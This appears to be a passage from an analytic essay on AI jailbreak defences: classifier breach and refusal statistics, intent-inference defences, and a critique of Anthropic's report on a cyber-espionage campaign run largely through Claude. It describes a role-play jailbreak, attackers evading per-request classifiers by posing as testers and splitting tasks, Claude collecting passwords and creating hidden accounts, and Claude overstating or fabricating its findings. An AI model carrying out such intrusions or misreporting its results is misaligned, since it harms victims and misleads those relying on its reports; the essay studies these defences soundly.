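The table compares four versions. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight restricted questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Compute use is shown relative to the first version, which is set at 100.

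| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

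The lower overhead is the clearest gain. The evidence on security is weaker, because the last row is based on a single breach in about 1,736 hours of testing. At the first system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts working outside the contest also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

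Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But in their table, the earlier type of system has a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design.

These refusal rates aren't quite false positive rates, since nobody knows which of the refused requests were harmful. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce 500 refusals. How many of those were real attempts to get restricted information depends on the base rate.

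### Two people with the same question

A toxicologist and a poisoner can ask how much of a substance is fatal in the same words. A content classifier gives both requests the same score because a harm category describes the request, not the person making it. Sharma and colleagues' contest is a real example. They counted participants as active only if the classifiers had blocked their requests at least three times. The classifiers were right to block these requests, but the senders had Anthropic's permission and presumably wanted the prize money.

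Anthropic's approach avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the user's purpose. If some information is too dangerous to give to anyone, the classifier only has to recognise it. Many of its errors affect legitimate scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that unnecessary refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

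A system could ask users why they want the information. Anyone can type an answer such as "I am a toxicologist", so it is useful evidence only if poisoners are less likely than other users to give it.

### Inferring the request behind a prompt

Many jailbreaks surround a request with a story or other instructions. Some defences try to recover the plain request, which their designers often call the user's intention.

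*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) works backwards from the model's answer:

1. Let the model write an answer to the original prompt, without showing it to the user.
2. Ask a language model what request would have led to that answer.
3. Give the inferred request to the original model.
4. If the model refuses it, refuse the original prompt too.

The answer is harder for an attacker to disguise than the prompt, since the attacker doesn't write it directly. The paper reports better protection than existing defences, but one of its examples shows a limit. The researchers started with a request for a plan to steal from a charity. An automated attack turned this into a role-play about a heist, and the model produced a plan. The request inferred from the plan was "Steal from a high-value target." That was enough for a refusal, but it didn't mention the charity,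 because the attack had already removed it from the prompt. The method recovered the subject of the answer, which no longer quite matched the attack's original goal. It would presumably have inferred the same request if a novelist had asked for the heist.

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) looks at the prompt instead. The model first states the essential intention of the user's message, then answers with that statement in its context. In the paper's tests, this made several models consistently safer and left them about as helpful as before. The paper attributes the gain to the models being less likely to follow jailbreak prompts. The safety results don't measure how accurately the method infers intentions, because a model could become less likely to follow such prompts even when it described the intention badly, for example if the extra step led it to apply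 its safety rules.

*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) compares this method, which asks the model directly for the intention, with a defence that matches inputs and outputs. The tests used Qwen-2.5-14b and Llama3.1-8b, two fairly small models from 2024. Asking for the intention worked about as well overall, or slightly better, but it did poorly on complex jailbreaks because the model reads the manipulative text while analysing the intention. The comparison comes from the designers of the competing defence, and larger current models might be harder to mislead. Still, image detectors have much the same weakness against adaptive attacks.

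### How threat reports argue for a purpose

AI companies can also study what an account does over days or weeks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

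The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. A classifier that judged one request at a time would have had little evidence of malicious intent. Anthropic noticed sustained "suspicious activity" and learned what it was only through later investigation. The company spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

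Anthropic bases its account on several kinds of evidence, which vary in how much they reveal about purpose:

- The tools were mostly open-source programs for penetration testing, the authorised testing of a system by attacking it. Honest testers use them too, so they don't help to tell a tester from a spy.
- Claude received thousands of requests at peak times, several per second. This is good evidence of automation, which a testing firm might also use.
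- The targets included technology companies, banks and other financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A testing firm would need permission from every one of them.
- In the break-ins, Claude collected passwords and internal data and sorted the data by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, it also created a hidden account for later access. A tester might copy a few records to prove that a weakness was real, but would have little reason to search them for intelligence.
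- Anthropic believes that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer operations, which also fits spying better than testing.

The targets and the treatment of the stolen data make the operators' claim to be testers hard to believe. They are weaker evidence that the motive was espionage rather than crime, since a criminal group could sell the same data or access. Anthropic published no evidence for the separate claim that a particular state sponsored the operators.

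The account history also needs checking, because Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. This was a nuisance for the attackers, but it also means an investigator can't treat Claude's record of a successful break-in as proof that one happened. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions and notified the affected organisations, but it doesn't name them or describe how it validated the intrusions.

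Outsiders can check very little of this because the report contains no network addresses, code samples or account records that another security company could compare with its own data. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold them, such as protecting victims or an official investigation. But it also sells the model and uses the report to recommend AI for cyber defence, so independent confirmation would be valuable. By contrast, readers who doubt the phishing study can look at the 100 screenshots.

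The number of such claims is growing. Malpedia, an online inventory of malware and the groups that use it, lists one group designation for the November 2025 report and 37 for Anthropic's September 2026 threat report.
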